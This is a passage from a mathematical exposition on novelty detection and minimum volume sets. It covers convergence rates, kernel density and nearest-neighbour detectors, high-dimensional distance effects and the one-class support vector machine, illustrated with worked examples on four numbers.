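among those containing at least $\alpha - \varphi(G)$ of the examples. This sum prices complexity against volume, as *Open-Category Classification* does, but the price now follows from the sample size. Suppose the candidates are unions of cells in a grid on the unit square, with 10,000 examples and $q = 0.05$. The complexity term comes to about 0.07 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0.18 for a 15-by-15 grid. The finer grid wins only if it cuts the area by at least 0.11. With more examples, both terms shrink and finer shapes become affordable.

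The guarantee for this estimator is an oracle inequality, which compares it with the choice of someone who knew the true distribution. Let the error $\mathcal{E}$ be the excess volume plus the missing mass, counting either as zero if negative. With probability at least $1-q$,

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat G) \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda_\alpha}\right)\inf_{G\,:\,P(G)\ge\alpha}\{\mu(G) - \mu(G^*_\alpha) + 2\varphi(G)\}.$$

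If the total volume of the space is one, $1/\lambda_\alpha$ is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, so the factor in front is at most 11 for a 90% region. The inequality assumes that the distribution has a density and that, for every share, some minimum volume set holds exactly that share.

Scott and Nowak tested grids on samples of 100 to a million points from a bell-shaped distribution in the unit square. The version with $\nu = 0$ had lower total error than the original because it divided the error between mass and volume. They then tried decision trees, which cut the square into cells of different sizes, on a mixture of two such distributions. The penalty that gives the best theoretical rates was too large to produce meaningful regions until they multiplied it by 0.01. A second penalty tended to admit tiny isolated cells containing a single example each, so the region partly reverted to a bare list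 of examples. They fixed this by making the penalty grow with a cell's volume as well as its share of the examples. The revised penalty, combined with a vote over many shifted grids, gave a region almost identical to the true one from 10,000 points, though only in two dimensions.

### How fast the error falls

Determining how quickly an estimator improves requires assumptions about the shape of the true region or the density. Scott and Nowak assume that the density is bounded and that the boundary of the minimum volume set isn't too rough. When the unit cube is divided into $m^d$ equal cells, the boundary may cross at most a constant times $m^{d-1}$ of them, for every $m$. Their decision-tree estimator then has an expected error of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate for such boundaries.

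If only $d'$ of the measurements are relevant, for $d'$ of at least 2, the estimator achieves the better rate $(\ln n/n)^{1/d'}$, and it doesn't need to be given the list of relevant ones. A measurement counts as irrelevant only if the density stays the same as that measurement varies over its whole range. A measurement that hardly varies among the examples is therefore highly relevant, so the result doesn't cover data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

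Rigollet and Vert study the more common plug-in method, which estimates the density and keeps the points where the estimate exceeds $\lambda$. A user can change the threshold without estimating the density again, whereas a direct search for the best region has to start afresh. Besides independent sampling and a bounded density, their rates depend on three quantities:

- **Smoothness near the threshold.** A number $\beta$ describes how closely a polynomial can follow the density there. With $\beta = 1$, the density changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Away from the threshold, very little smoothness is enough.
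- **Behaviour of the density at the threshold.** The volume of points whose density differs from $\lambda$ by less than $\varepsilon$, but is not exactly $\lambda$, is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^\gamma$. A density that crosses the threshold with a definite slope has $\gamma = 1$. A lower $\gamma$ permits a flatter density, where small errors in the estimate move the boundary a long way.
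- **Dimension.** The number of measurements $d$ appears in the denominator of the exponent, because it governs how accurately anyone can estimate the density from $n$ examples.

They measure error in two ways. The first is the deficit in excess mass compared with the true level set, and its expected value is of order

$$n^{-(1+\gamma)\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The second is the volume of the region where the estimated and true regions disagree. With a small adjustment to the threshold, this is of order $(n/\ln n)^{-\gamma\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Rigollet and Vert also prove that when $\gamma\beta \le 1$, no estimator can improve on these rates for all densities that satisfy the assumptions.

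With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, and ignoring logarithms, the rates imply the following.

| Error | Rate | Increase in examples that halves it, $d = 2$ | Same, $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess volume plus missing mass (Scott and Nowak) | $n^{-1/d}$ | 4 times | 1.05 million times |
| Deficit in excess mass (Rigollet and Vert) | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | 4 times | 2,048 times |
| Volume of disagreement (Rigollet and Vert) | $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ | 16 times | 4.2 million times |

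The rows rest on different assumptions, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The deficit in excess mass falls fastest because mistakes near the boundary, where the density is close to $\lambda$, add little to it. For a conservative concept, the important quantity is how much the region wrongly admits, which is closer to what the last row measures.

Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, gives an identity that separates two reasons why a region may be too large. Written for a single distribution, it is

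$$\mu(\hat G) - \mu(G^*_\alpha) = \frac{P(\hat G) - \alpha}{\lambda_\alpha} + W(\hat G).$$

The first term is positive when the region holds more than the required share. The second is never negative and is the extra volume due to the region's wrong shape, which equals the deficit in excess mass divided by $\lambda_\alpha$. Moving the threshold can correct the first term, but the second depends on whether the estimated density ranks points correctly. For regions that predict an outcome from other measurements, Ohn proves that this extra volume shrinks no faster, up to a logarithmic factor, than the square of the best error rate for the density. That rate depends on all the dimensions. A region can therefore hold almost exactly 90% of positive instances and still be much larger than necessary.

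### Classification against an artificial background

Engineers often turn a one-class problem into an ordinary one by generating random instances and labelling them negative. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, show exactly when this is justified. Suppose the background instances come from a known distribution, such as the uniform one on a cube of volume one, and that $h(x)$ is the density of positive instances relative to that background. Give the positive class a total weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the background $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The probability that an instance at $x$ is positive is then

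$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x) + \lambda},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \lambda$. The best possible classifier therefore accepts the density level set. Steinwart and colleagues also show that excess mass equals one minus $(1+\lambda)$ times the classification error, so Hartigan's criterion had been a classification problem all along.

This makes it possible to compare detectors without real negative instances, by counting the held-back positive examples that each detector rejects and the background points that it accepts. The second count estimates the volume of the region that the detector accepts. Steinwart and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate, from positive examples alone, the volume of the region where a detector disagrees with the true level set, but they prove that this volume goes to zero if and only if the classification error approaches its minimum. They also build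 a classifier whose error reaches that minimum in the limit for any positive distribution with a density relative to the background. Their largest experiment used 12 features of a computer's outgoing network traffic over 16 months, with 4,000 positive examples and 10,000 uniform background points for training. The new classifier matched a mixture of Gaussian densities at nearly every threshold.

Approaching the limit can take a very large number of background points when there are many measurements. Suppose the positive instances fill a box that spans half the range of each of 20 measurements. The box occupies $2^{-20}$ of the cube, about one part in a million, so 10,000 background points will almost certainly all fall outside it. A region 10% wider in every direction has 6.7 times the volume and will probably contain none of them either, so the background points give no basis for choosing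 the tighter region.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. At $\lambda = 1$, accepting the wider region raises the true classification error by less than three parts in a million, which no practical sample could detect. At $\lambda = 500{,}000$, a single background point inside the region would add 50 times as much to the weighted error as rejecting every positive example. The background sample would need many millions of points, and that number doubles with every further measurement. Sampling only from a tight box around the examples can reduce the number somewhat, but if the positive instances fill a ball in 20 dimensions, the ball takes up about one part in 40 million of even the tightest box.

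### What a computer can find

Some classes of shapes do not require exponentially many examples. Balls in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$, and ellipsoids about $d^2/2$, so a number of examples polynomial in $d$ is enough to do nearly as well as the best region in either class, whatever the distribution. But step 4 of Scott and Nowak's estimator requires finding the smallest qualifying region, which can be intractable. A computer can quickly find the smallest ball that contains all of the examples, but finding the smallest one that contains 90% of them is NP-hard. No algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every data set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

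An easy approximation is to try only balls centred on an example. Some such ball covers the required share with at most twice the optimal radius, which in 20 dimensions can mean a million times the volume. An algorithm published in 2002 by Bădoiu, Har-Peled and Indyk reduced the factor on the radius to $1 + O(1/\log d)$. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, improve on it by returning an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Its volume is at most

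$$\exp\!\left(d^{\,2/3 + o(1)}\right)$$

times that of the best ball that covers slightly more than the required share, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as $d$ grows. This is equivalent to a factor of $1 + d^{-1/3+o(1)}$ on the radius. A variant of the method competes with unions of a few balls.

Gao and colleagues also prove that the change of shape is necessary if P $\ne$ NP. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm that must return a ball can guarantee a factor of $1 + d^{-\varepsilon}$ on the radius, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

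A small factor on the radius can still make the volume much larger. Ignoring constants, the radius factor in 1,000 dimensions is about 1.1, and a ball with a 10% larger radius has about $10^{41}$ times the volume. If the examples inside the best ball spread evenly in all directions, the guarantee is much better, with a volume factor of $\exp(O(\sqrt d))$.

Balls fit poorly when measurements vary together, which is a reason to compare with the best ellipsoid instead. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, by Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), shows that this is even harder. If the ellipsoid may be arbitrarily flat, approximating the smallest ellipsoid's volume within any factor is NP-hard, because an algorithm that did so could also tell whether most of the points lie on a common lower-dimensional plane, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

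Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of an ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest. When $\kappa$ is bounded, the new algorithm finds an ellipsoid whose volume is at most

$$(4\kappa)^{2g(d+1)}$$

times that of the best one, where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. In exchange, the share of examples left outside may rise by a factor proportional to $1/g$. With $\kappa = 100$, $d = 20$ and $g = 0.1$, the volume may be nearly $10^{11}$ times the optimum. A guarantee based on the best ball would have allowed roughly $\kappa^d$, or $10^{40}$. Some dependence on $\kappa$ seems unavoidable. If the small-set expansion conjecture is true, an unproven but well-studied claim about how hard it is to find poorly connected groups in a network, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the volume factor below $\kappa^{cd}$, for some small constant $c$, while leaving out only slightly more of the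 examples than the best ellipsoid does.

These are worst-case results, and real examples may be far easier. But the hard cases for ellipsoids arise when most examples lie close to a flat surface and the rest do not, which is also when a tight region would exclude the most volume. The 10,000 screwdriver scans could well be like this, since screwdrivers vary in far fewer ways than a 3D scan has measurements.

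## Kernel density and nearest-neighbour detectors in many dimensions

The plug-in method needs an estimate of the density before it can cut the density at a threshold. The most common choice is the kernel density estimate, which places a small bump over every example and adds the bumps up. For $n$ examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with $d$ measurements each, it is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{nh^d}\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right),$$

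where $K$ is the kernel, here a Gaussian curve, and $h$ is the kernel width. The novelty score is $-\hat p(x)$, so the detector accepts every instance whose estimated density reaches the threshold. A Gaussian curve falls towards zero away from its centre, so any positive threshold gives a bounded region. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes what happens at the two extremes of $h$. As $h$ approaches zero, the estimate becomes a row of spikes at the observations, and as $h$ grows large, all detail disappears.

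### Kernel width and the four numbers

Suppose the detector sets its threshold at the lowest estimated density among 3, 5, 13 and 19, so that it accepts all four. At each width in the table below, the lowest density is at 19.

| Kernel width | Accepted region | Total length | Whole numbers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 to 5.36, and specks at 13 and 19 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.79 to 7.86 and 12.54 to 19 | 13.5 | 14 |
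| 5 | 0.15 to 19 | 18.8 | 19 |

At width 1, the specks are less than a millionth of a unit wide, so the detector accepts 13 but rejects 12.99, which is close to memorising the examples. At width 5, the region is longer than the smallest box, which runs from 3 to 19. It stops at 19 because 19 sets the threshold, but it extends almost three units below 3, where the bumps over 3 and 5 overlap. When $h$ is very large, ranking points by density is the same as ranking them by distance from the mean, so the region settles at 1 to 19, as with the crude score in the first section.

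The kernel width therefore largely determines how conservative the concept is, as it does in the one-class support vector machine. But the threshold matters too. At width 1, the density at 19 comes almost entirely from 19's own bump, and a new instance would have no bump of its own. Scoring each example by the density estimated from the other three instead reduces the score of 19 to nearly zero, and a threshold at that level accepts everything from about −3 to 25.

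Statisticians have several rules for choosing the width. Chen (2025), in *Density Estimation*, gives Silverman's rule of thumb for one dimension,

$$h = 0.9\,\min\{\hat\sigma,\ \mathrm{IQR}/1.34\}\; n^{-1/5},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the examples and IQR is the range of their middle half. For the four numbers, it gives 5.0, the widest kernel in the table. Another method, least squares cross-validation, picks the width that minimises an estimate of the total squared error. Both aim for an accurate density, and squared error counts an overestimate as no worse than an underestimate of the same size. A designer who fears false acceptances would not weigh them equally, and might choose a narrower kernel than either rule recommends.

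### Bias, variance and the rate

At a fixed point $x$, the estimate has two sources of error. One is that smoothing blurs the density. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat p(x) = \int K(v)\,p(x - hv)\,dv.$$

If we expand $p$ around $x$, the constant term gives the true density $p(x)$ and the linear term cancels because the kernel is symmetric. The quadratic term leaves a bias of about

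$$\frac{h^2}{2}\,\mu_K\,\nabla^2 p(x),$$

where $\mu_K$ is the kernel's variance in each direction and $\nabla^2 p$ is the sum of the density's second derivatives. The bias is negative at a peak and positive in a gap between two clusters, where the density curves upwards. Smoothing therefore tends to fill gaps, which leads to false acceptances there.

The other source is chance. Only examples within a distance of about $h$ from $x$ contribute much, and there are roughly $nh^d p(x)$ of these. The variance of the estimate is about

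$$\frac{p(x)}{nh^d}\int K(v)^2\,dv.$$

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it has the form

$$C_1 h^4 + \frac{C_2}{nh^d}.$$

A narrower kernel reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, which gives an error of order

$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

The mean squared error of a kernel density estimate from $n$ examples shrinks at best as $n^{-4/5}$ in one dimension. Chen notes that this is faster than the $n^{-2/3}$ of a histogram but slower than the $n^{-1}$ possible when the family of distributions is known and only its parameters have to be fitted. In 20 dimensions the kernel estimate's rate is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many examples, compared with about 2.4 times in one dimension. The derivation assumes independent sampling and a density with bounded second derivatives.

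No estimator avoids this. Lim (2026), in *More on Kernel Density Estimation*, proves that the best possible rate for densities of smoothness $\beta$ is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which equals the rate above when $\beta = 2$. The proof of the lower bound covers all values of $\beta$ except whole numbers. It starts from a uniform density on a cube, divides the cube into small cells, and adds to each cell either a slight ripple or the same ripple upside down. If the ripples are small enough, no estimator can reliably tell from $n$ examples which way up each one is, so any estimator gets a fixed share of them wrong on average. Smoother densities allow faster rates, but recovering the one-dimensional rate in 20 dimensions would take $\beta = 40$. The kernels that exploit such smoothness also have to be negative in places, so the estimated density can be negative.

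Rates leave out constants, which matter for actual sample sizes. A Gaussian example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the positive instances follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, and we estimate its density at the centre with a Gaussian kernel. The expected squared error, as a fraction of the squared true density, is

$$\left[(1+h^2)^{-d/2} - 1\right]^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[\big(h^2(2+h^2)\big)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right].$$

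The middle column of the next table gives the number of examples needed to bring this down to 0.1, a typical error of 32%, at the best possible width. The last column follows *The curse of dimensionality*, an online chapter, and gives the number needed to match the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension, ignoring the constants. The chapter gives about six times as many for three dimensions, and the other rows come from the same formula, $100^{(4+d)/5}$.

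| Measurements | Examples for a 32% error at the centre of a Gaussian | Examples to match 100 in one dimension, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 19 | 251 |
| 3 | 67 | 631 |
| 5 | 768 | 3,981 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 398,000 |
| 20 | 19 trillion | 4 billion |

By comparison, Gao and colleagues' algorithm, which is judged only against the best ball, needs a number of examples proportional to $d^2/\gamma^2$, where $d$ is the number of measurements and $\gamma$ is a small allowance in the share covered. For 20 measurements and an allowance of 5%, that is 160,000 times an unstated constant.

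Density is easy to estimate at the centre of a Gaussian. A detector draws its boundary where the density is low and few examples lie nearby, so the relative error there is larger. Silverman shows this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, most of them short and a few very long. A kernel width of 20 days produces spurious noise in the long tail. A width of 60 days still leaves a slight bump there and exaggerates the spread of the main group.

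When a program searches for acceptable instances, accuracy at one fixed point is not enough, because the search may find the points where the estimate errs most. Lim proves a bound that holds at all points of a bounded region at once, for any kernel that is smooth enough and vanishes beyond some distance. In a fixed dimension, this stronger guarantee adds only about a logarithmic factor. The bound applies to the difference between the estimate and the blurred density, so the bias remains, and in 20 dimensions the number of examples needed is still impractically large.

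### Distances to the nearest examples

A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance $R_k(x)$ from an instance to its $k$-th nearest example as the novelty score. This is another way to estimate density. A ball of radius $R_k(x)$ around $x$ contains $k$ of the $n$ examples, which suggests the estimate

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,R_k(x)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one. A larger distance always means a lower estimate, so a threshold on either quantity gives the same accepted region. When $k = 1$, the region is the union of balls that Devroye and Wise proposed in 1980.

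Unlike a fixed kernel, the ball expands where examples are sparse. Chen explains that the variance of the estimate is therefore about $1/k$ in any number of dimensions, while the bias is of order $(k/n)^{2/d}$. Dimension now affects the bias instead of the variance, but balancing the squared bias against the variance gives the same rate as before, $n^{-4/(4+d)}$.

The four numbers are at distances 2, 2, 6 and 6 from their nearest neighbours. If the threshold is the largest of these distances, the detector accepts everything from −3 to 25. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) proposes instead to compare the new instance's distance with the whole list. The score is the fraction of examples whose distance is at least as large, and the detector rejects the instance if the score is below a chosen false rejection rate. With these four examples and a rate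 above zero, only two accepted regions are possible. Rates up to one half give −3 to 25, and higher rates give 1 to 7, 11 to 15 and 17 to 21.

As the number of examples grows, this fraction converges to the probability that a random positive instance has a density no higher than that of the new one. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) shows that, under technical conditions on the density, the instances for which this probability is at least 5% form the minimum volume set that holds 95% of the positive distribution. The detector therefore approaches this set, but the result is asymptotic and does not establish how large the sample must be.

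A single threshold on distance works poorly when some parts of the concept are denser than others. An instance just outside a tight cluster may be closer to its neighbours than the members of a loose cluster are to theirs. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing the density around an instance with the density around its neighbours. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, set out the calculation:

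1. Find the set $N_k(x)$ of the $k$ examples nearest to $x$.
2. For each neighbour $o$, take the reachability distance $\max\{R_k(o), \lVert x-o\rVert\}$, which is never shorter than the neighbour's own $k$-th distance.
3. Average these distances and take the reciprocal, which gives a local density $\ell(x)$.
4. Divide each neighbour's local density by that of $x$, and average the ratios:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\ell(o)}{\ell(x)}.$$

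A score near 1 means that the density around an instance is about the same as the density around its neighbours. With $k = 1$, all four example numbers score exactly 1. The number 8 scores 1.5 because it is three away from 5, whose own neighbour is only two away. But 24 scores 1, even though it is five away from 19, because 19 is six away from its own neighbour. A threshold of 1 accepts 1 to 7 and everything from just above 9 up to 25. This region is tighter around the close pair and very loose around the distant one, which suits a conservative concept only if the gap between 13 and 19 reflects real variety rather than a shortage of examples. A score well above 1 should indicate an outlier, but Zimek and colleagues note that the definition does not specify how far above 1 it must be.

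### A guarantee that grows only linearly with dimension

Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, prove a finite-sample bound for nearest-neighbour scores that looks much better than the rates for density. Let $p = k/n$, let $r(x)$ be the radius of the smallest ball around $x$ that truly holds a share $p$ of the distribution, and let $\hat r(x)$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest example. With probability at least $1-q$, every $x$ satisfies

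$$|\hat r(x) - r(x)| \le C\left(b^2 + b\sqrt p\right), \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left((d+1)\ln 2n + \ln\frac{8}{q}\right)}.$$

The quantity in the first pair of brackets is an error in probability, which the constant $C$ converts into a distance. For $d = 20$, $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$, the error is 0.11 with 10,000 examples, which is too large to be useful because the ball should hold a probability of only 0.01. With a million examples, the error is about 0.005. A million examples is a lot, but far fewer than 19 trillion, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

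The bound avoids the exponential growth because the radius $r(x)$ describes a whole ball, which is easier to estimate than the density at a point. For 20 independent measurements, each uniform between 0 and 1, a ball that holds 1% of the instances has a radius of roughly two thirds of the typical distance between two instances. The detector can measure such a radius accurately and still miss any finer structure. Shrinking $p$ to recover that structure brings back the exponential growth.

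The constant $C$ exists only if slightly enlarging or shrinking the ball changes the probability inside it. A gap in the distribution can break this condition. If half of the instances lie between 3 and 5 and the other half between 13 and 19, the interval around 4 that holds half of them has radius 1, but any larger share requires a radius of more than 9. Gu and colleagues require the condition only at almost every point that the distribution can produce, so applying the bound to an artificial instance far from the data means assuming the condition there too.

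Distance scores also change slowly. An instance's score changes by no more than the distance the instance moves, whether the score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest example or the average distance to the $k$ nearest. A tiny change to a picture therefore could not produce the jump from panda to gibbon that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found. But slow change is a drawback when a small difference is deadly. A lethal trace of botulinum toxin barely moves a burrito in a space that measures ingredients by weight, so the burrito's novelty score barely rises.

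### Concentration, irrelevant measurements and hubs

People often use the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for three different effects in many dimensions: density estimates converge slowly, distances become more alike, and a few points become neighbours of a great many others.

Zimek and colleagues present a theorem about distances that Beyer and colleagues published in 1999. Let $\lVert X_d \rVert$ be the length of a random instance with $d$ measurements, and let $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ be the distances to the farthest and closest points. If

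$$\operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{\lVert X_d\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert X_d\rVert}\right) \to 0, \quad\text{then}\quad \frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}} \to 0.$$

Independent measurements with the same distribution satisfy the condition. If each is uniform between 0 and 1, the distance between two instances averages about $0.41\sqrt d$, while its standard deviation stays near 0.24 however large $d$ is. The relative spread is about 6% with 100 measurements and 0.6% with 10,000. The condition fails if the measurements move together. For example, if all 1,000 measurements are copies of one number, the relative spread is the same as with that number alone.

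Concentration does not necessarily make distance-based detectors useless in many dimensions. Zimek and colleagues argue that it is not the main problem, because the theorem concerns points from the same distribution, and an outlier comes from a different one. They drew 100,000 instances from a uniform distribution and added one outlier with the value 0.9 in every measurement. That value is unremarkable in a single measurement, but the outlier stood out more clearly as the number of measurements grew.

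Each measurement adds a little evidence that the outlier is unusual, and this evidence accumulates faster than the noise. With 100 measurements, the outlier is typically 4.93 away from an ordinary instance, while ordinary instances are typically 4.08 away from each other. The difference of 0.85 is 3.5 times the standard deviation of the distances between ordinary instances. With 1,000 measurements, the difference grows to 11 times the standard deviation.

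Irrelevant measurements have the opposite effect. Zimek and colleagues kept the total at 100 and varied how many of the outlier's values were 0.9, drawing the rest from the ordinary distribution. If $r$ of the $d$ measurements are informative, the gap divided by the standard deviation grows roughly as

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt d}.$$

When all ten measurements are informative, the gap is 1.1 standard deviations. Adding 90 irrelevant measurements reduces it to 0.4, so the outlier no longer stands out from the other points.

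Discarding irrelevant measurements would help, but a one-class learner has no negative examples to show which those are. The relevant measurements may also vary between outliers. For instance, a test for botulinum does not detect iodine-131. There are $2^d$ subsets of the measurements, too many to search when $d$ is large, and almost any instance looks strange in some subset. For example, a detector might reject instances more than three standard deviations from the mean in any one measurement. With 1,000 independent Gaussian measurements, it would reject 93% of ordinary instances. Zimek and colleagues recommend choosing a few candidate subsets before looking at the instance under test.

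The concentration of distances makes thresholds hard to choose. When each instance has 1,000 uniform measurements, the average distance between instances is 12.9 and almost every pair is between 12 and 14 apart, so a modest change in the threshold can decide whether the detector accepts nothing or everything. The scores may still rank instances well even when they are almost identical. This favours methods that compare a score with those of known examples over methods that fix a distance in advance.

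The $k$-hubness of an example is the number of other examples that have it among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average is always $k$, but Radovanović and colleagues found in 2009 and 2010 that in many dimensions a few examples, called hubs, have very high counts and many have low ones. An example with a low count may be far from most others, so a detector can give it a high novelty score and falsely reject it even though nothing about it is unusual. Low and colleagues later found that hubs do not always appear in high-dimensional data and can appear in low-dimensional data, so dimension alone may not be the cause.

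Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. With 1,000 uniform measurements, an instance at the exact centre, with the value 0.5 in every measurement, is about 9.1 away from each example, while the examples are about 12.9 away from each other. A nearest-neighbour detector therefore rates this instance as more normal than any real example, although no example resembles it. A program that searched for the lowest novelty score would move towards this point. Whether a central instance should count as normal is a question about density itself, covered in a later section.

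### When the data vary in only a few directions

All the rates above depend on the number of measurements, but real data may vary in far fewer directions, as the screwdriver scans probably do. Data have intrinsic dimension $\nu$ if a small ball of radius $h$ around a typical instance holds a probability proportional to $h^\nu$. Up to a constant, about $nh^\nu$ of the $n$ examples then fall inside the ball. With $h = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, that is about 100 when $\nu = 2$ and practically none when $\nu = 20$.

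Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension*, bound the random error of the kernel estimate in terms of the data's volume dimension, which measures how fast the probability of a ball shrinks with its radius. The bound holds at all points and over a range of kernel widths at once. When the data lie on a sufficiently well-behaved lower-dimensional surface, it matches the known rate for the surface's own dimension. The user does not need to find the surface first, because the estimate depends only on how many examples lie nearby.

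The result, like Lim's uniform bound, concerns the difference between the estimate and the blurred density. The ordinary density cannot be the target here, because instances that lie exactly on a surface have none, and the estimate at a point on the surface grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. A density can still be defined along the surface. If that density is smooth and the surface bends gently, the bias remains of order $h^2$ relative to it, and the overall rate becomes $n^{-4/(4+\nu)}$.

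A low intrinsic dimension $\nu$ reduces both the number of examples a conservative concept needs and the volume it accepts. The accepted region is roughly a tube around the surface where the examples lie, about as thick as the kernel width $h$, so in $d$ dimensions its volume is proportional to $h^{d-\nu}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ measurements and $\nu = 2$, halving $h$ requires four times as many examples for the same relative accuracy and divides the tube's volume by $2^{998}$.

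Two assumptions limit this benefit. The first restricts the shape of the surface. Gu and colleagues require every ball around a normal instance to hold a probability of at least $a r^b$, where $r$ is the ball's radius, $a$ may vary from place to place, and $b$ serves as the intrinsic dimension. This rules out thin ridges and sharp outward points, where examples would be too rare to show that the concept extends there. A rare but legitimate kind of burrito could be such a ridge.

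The other assumption is that the measurements contain little noise. If each of 1,000 measurements has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, two scans of the same object are about 0.45 apart. A kernel much narrower than that responds to the noise, which varies in all 1,000 directions, and the favourable rate no longer applies. The tube therefore cannot be much thinner than 0.45, so the detector will accept any harmful change that moves an instance by much less than that.

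## The one-class support vector machine

A kernel density estimate puts an equally tall bump over every example. The one-class support vector machine also adds up bumps, but it chooses their heights and often sets many of them to zero. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) presents the method as a way to find a simple region that holds a chosen share of future instances, without estimating the density first.

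### Separating the examples from the origin

An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary that lies as far as possible from both. With one class there is nothing on the other side, so Schölkopf and colleagues use the origin instead. To allow curved regions, the method maps each instance $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in a feature space, which usually has many more dimensions than the data. The algorithm never computes $\Phi(x)$ itself, because it needs only inner products, and the kernel supplies these:

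$$k(x,y) = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(y)\rangle.$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x) = 1$, so every instance lies on a sphere of radius one around the origin. All the inner products are positive, so no two instances are as much as a right angle apart, and a flat boundary can always separate the examples from the origin by cutting off a cap of the sphere. (For such kernels, the smallest sphere around the examples in feature space gives the same accepted region.)

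The boundary consists of the points where $\langle w, \Phi(x)\rangle = \rho$, at a distance $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$ from the origin. For $n$ examples, the learner solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The first and last terms together push the boundary away from the origin. The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short of the boundary, and the parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for falling short. A small $\nu$ heavily penalizes leaving an example out.

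To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\alpha_i$ to each example's boundary constraint and $\beta_i$ to the constraint $\xi_i \ge 0$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i + \beta_i = \frac{1}{\nu n}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Substituting these back leaves the dual problem, which involves only the kernel:

$$\min_\alpha\ \frac12 \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n},\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

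Schölkopf and colleagues solve it by adjusting two weights at a time, since changing one alone would break the requirement that they sum to one. The examples with positive weight are the support vectors. One whose weight is strictly between zero and the cap $1/(\nu n)$ lies exactly on the boundary, so its score gives the value of $\rho$. The detector accepts $x$ when

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i, x) \ge \rho,$$

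and after training it no longer needs the examples with zero weight.

### The four numbers, reweighted

With the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/50)$, a Gaussian of width 5, and no outliers allowed, the numbers 3 and 5 have a similarity of 0.92, and 13 and 19 have a similarity of 0.49. Solving the dual problem gives 3, 5, 13 and 19 the weights 0.42, 0, 0.23 and 0.34, so the support vectors are 3, 13 and 19. Each of these scores exactly $\rho = 0.458$, and 5 scores slightly more. The accepted region runs from 3 to 5.6 and from 13 to 19.

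The equally weighted density estimate of the same width accepted everything from 0.15 to 19, because its threshold had to be as low as the density at 19. The number 9, in the middle of the gap between 5 and 13, scored 37% above that threshold.

The support vector machine corrects this by shifting weight between examples. It minimizes a sum over all pairs of examples, in which each pair's similarity is multiplied by both weights, so giving weight to two similar examples increases the sum. Since 5 is nearly a copy of 3, it loses all its weight, and the pair's combined share falls from 0.50 to 0.42. The isolated 19 gains weight until it scores as high as 3 and 13. The threshold can then be higher relative to scores in the gap, and 9 now scores 8% below it.

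The next table repeats the comparison at other widths.

| Kernel width | Total length, equal weights | Region of the support vector machine | Total length | Whole numbers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 to 5, and specks at 13 and 19 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 3 to 5 and 13 to 19 | 8.0 | 10 |
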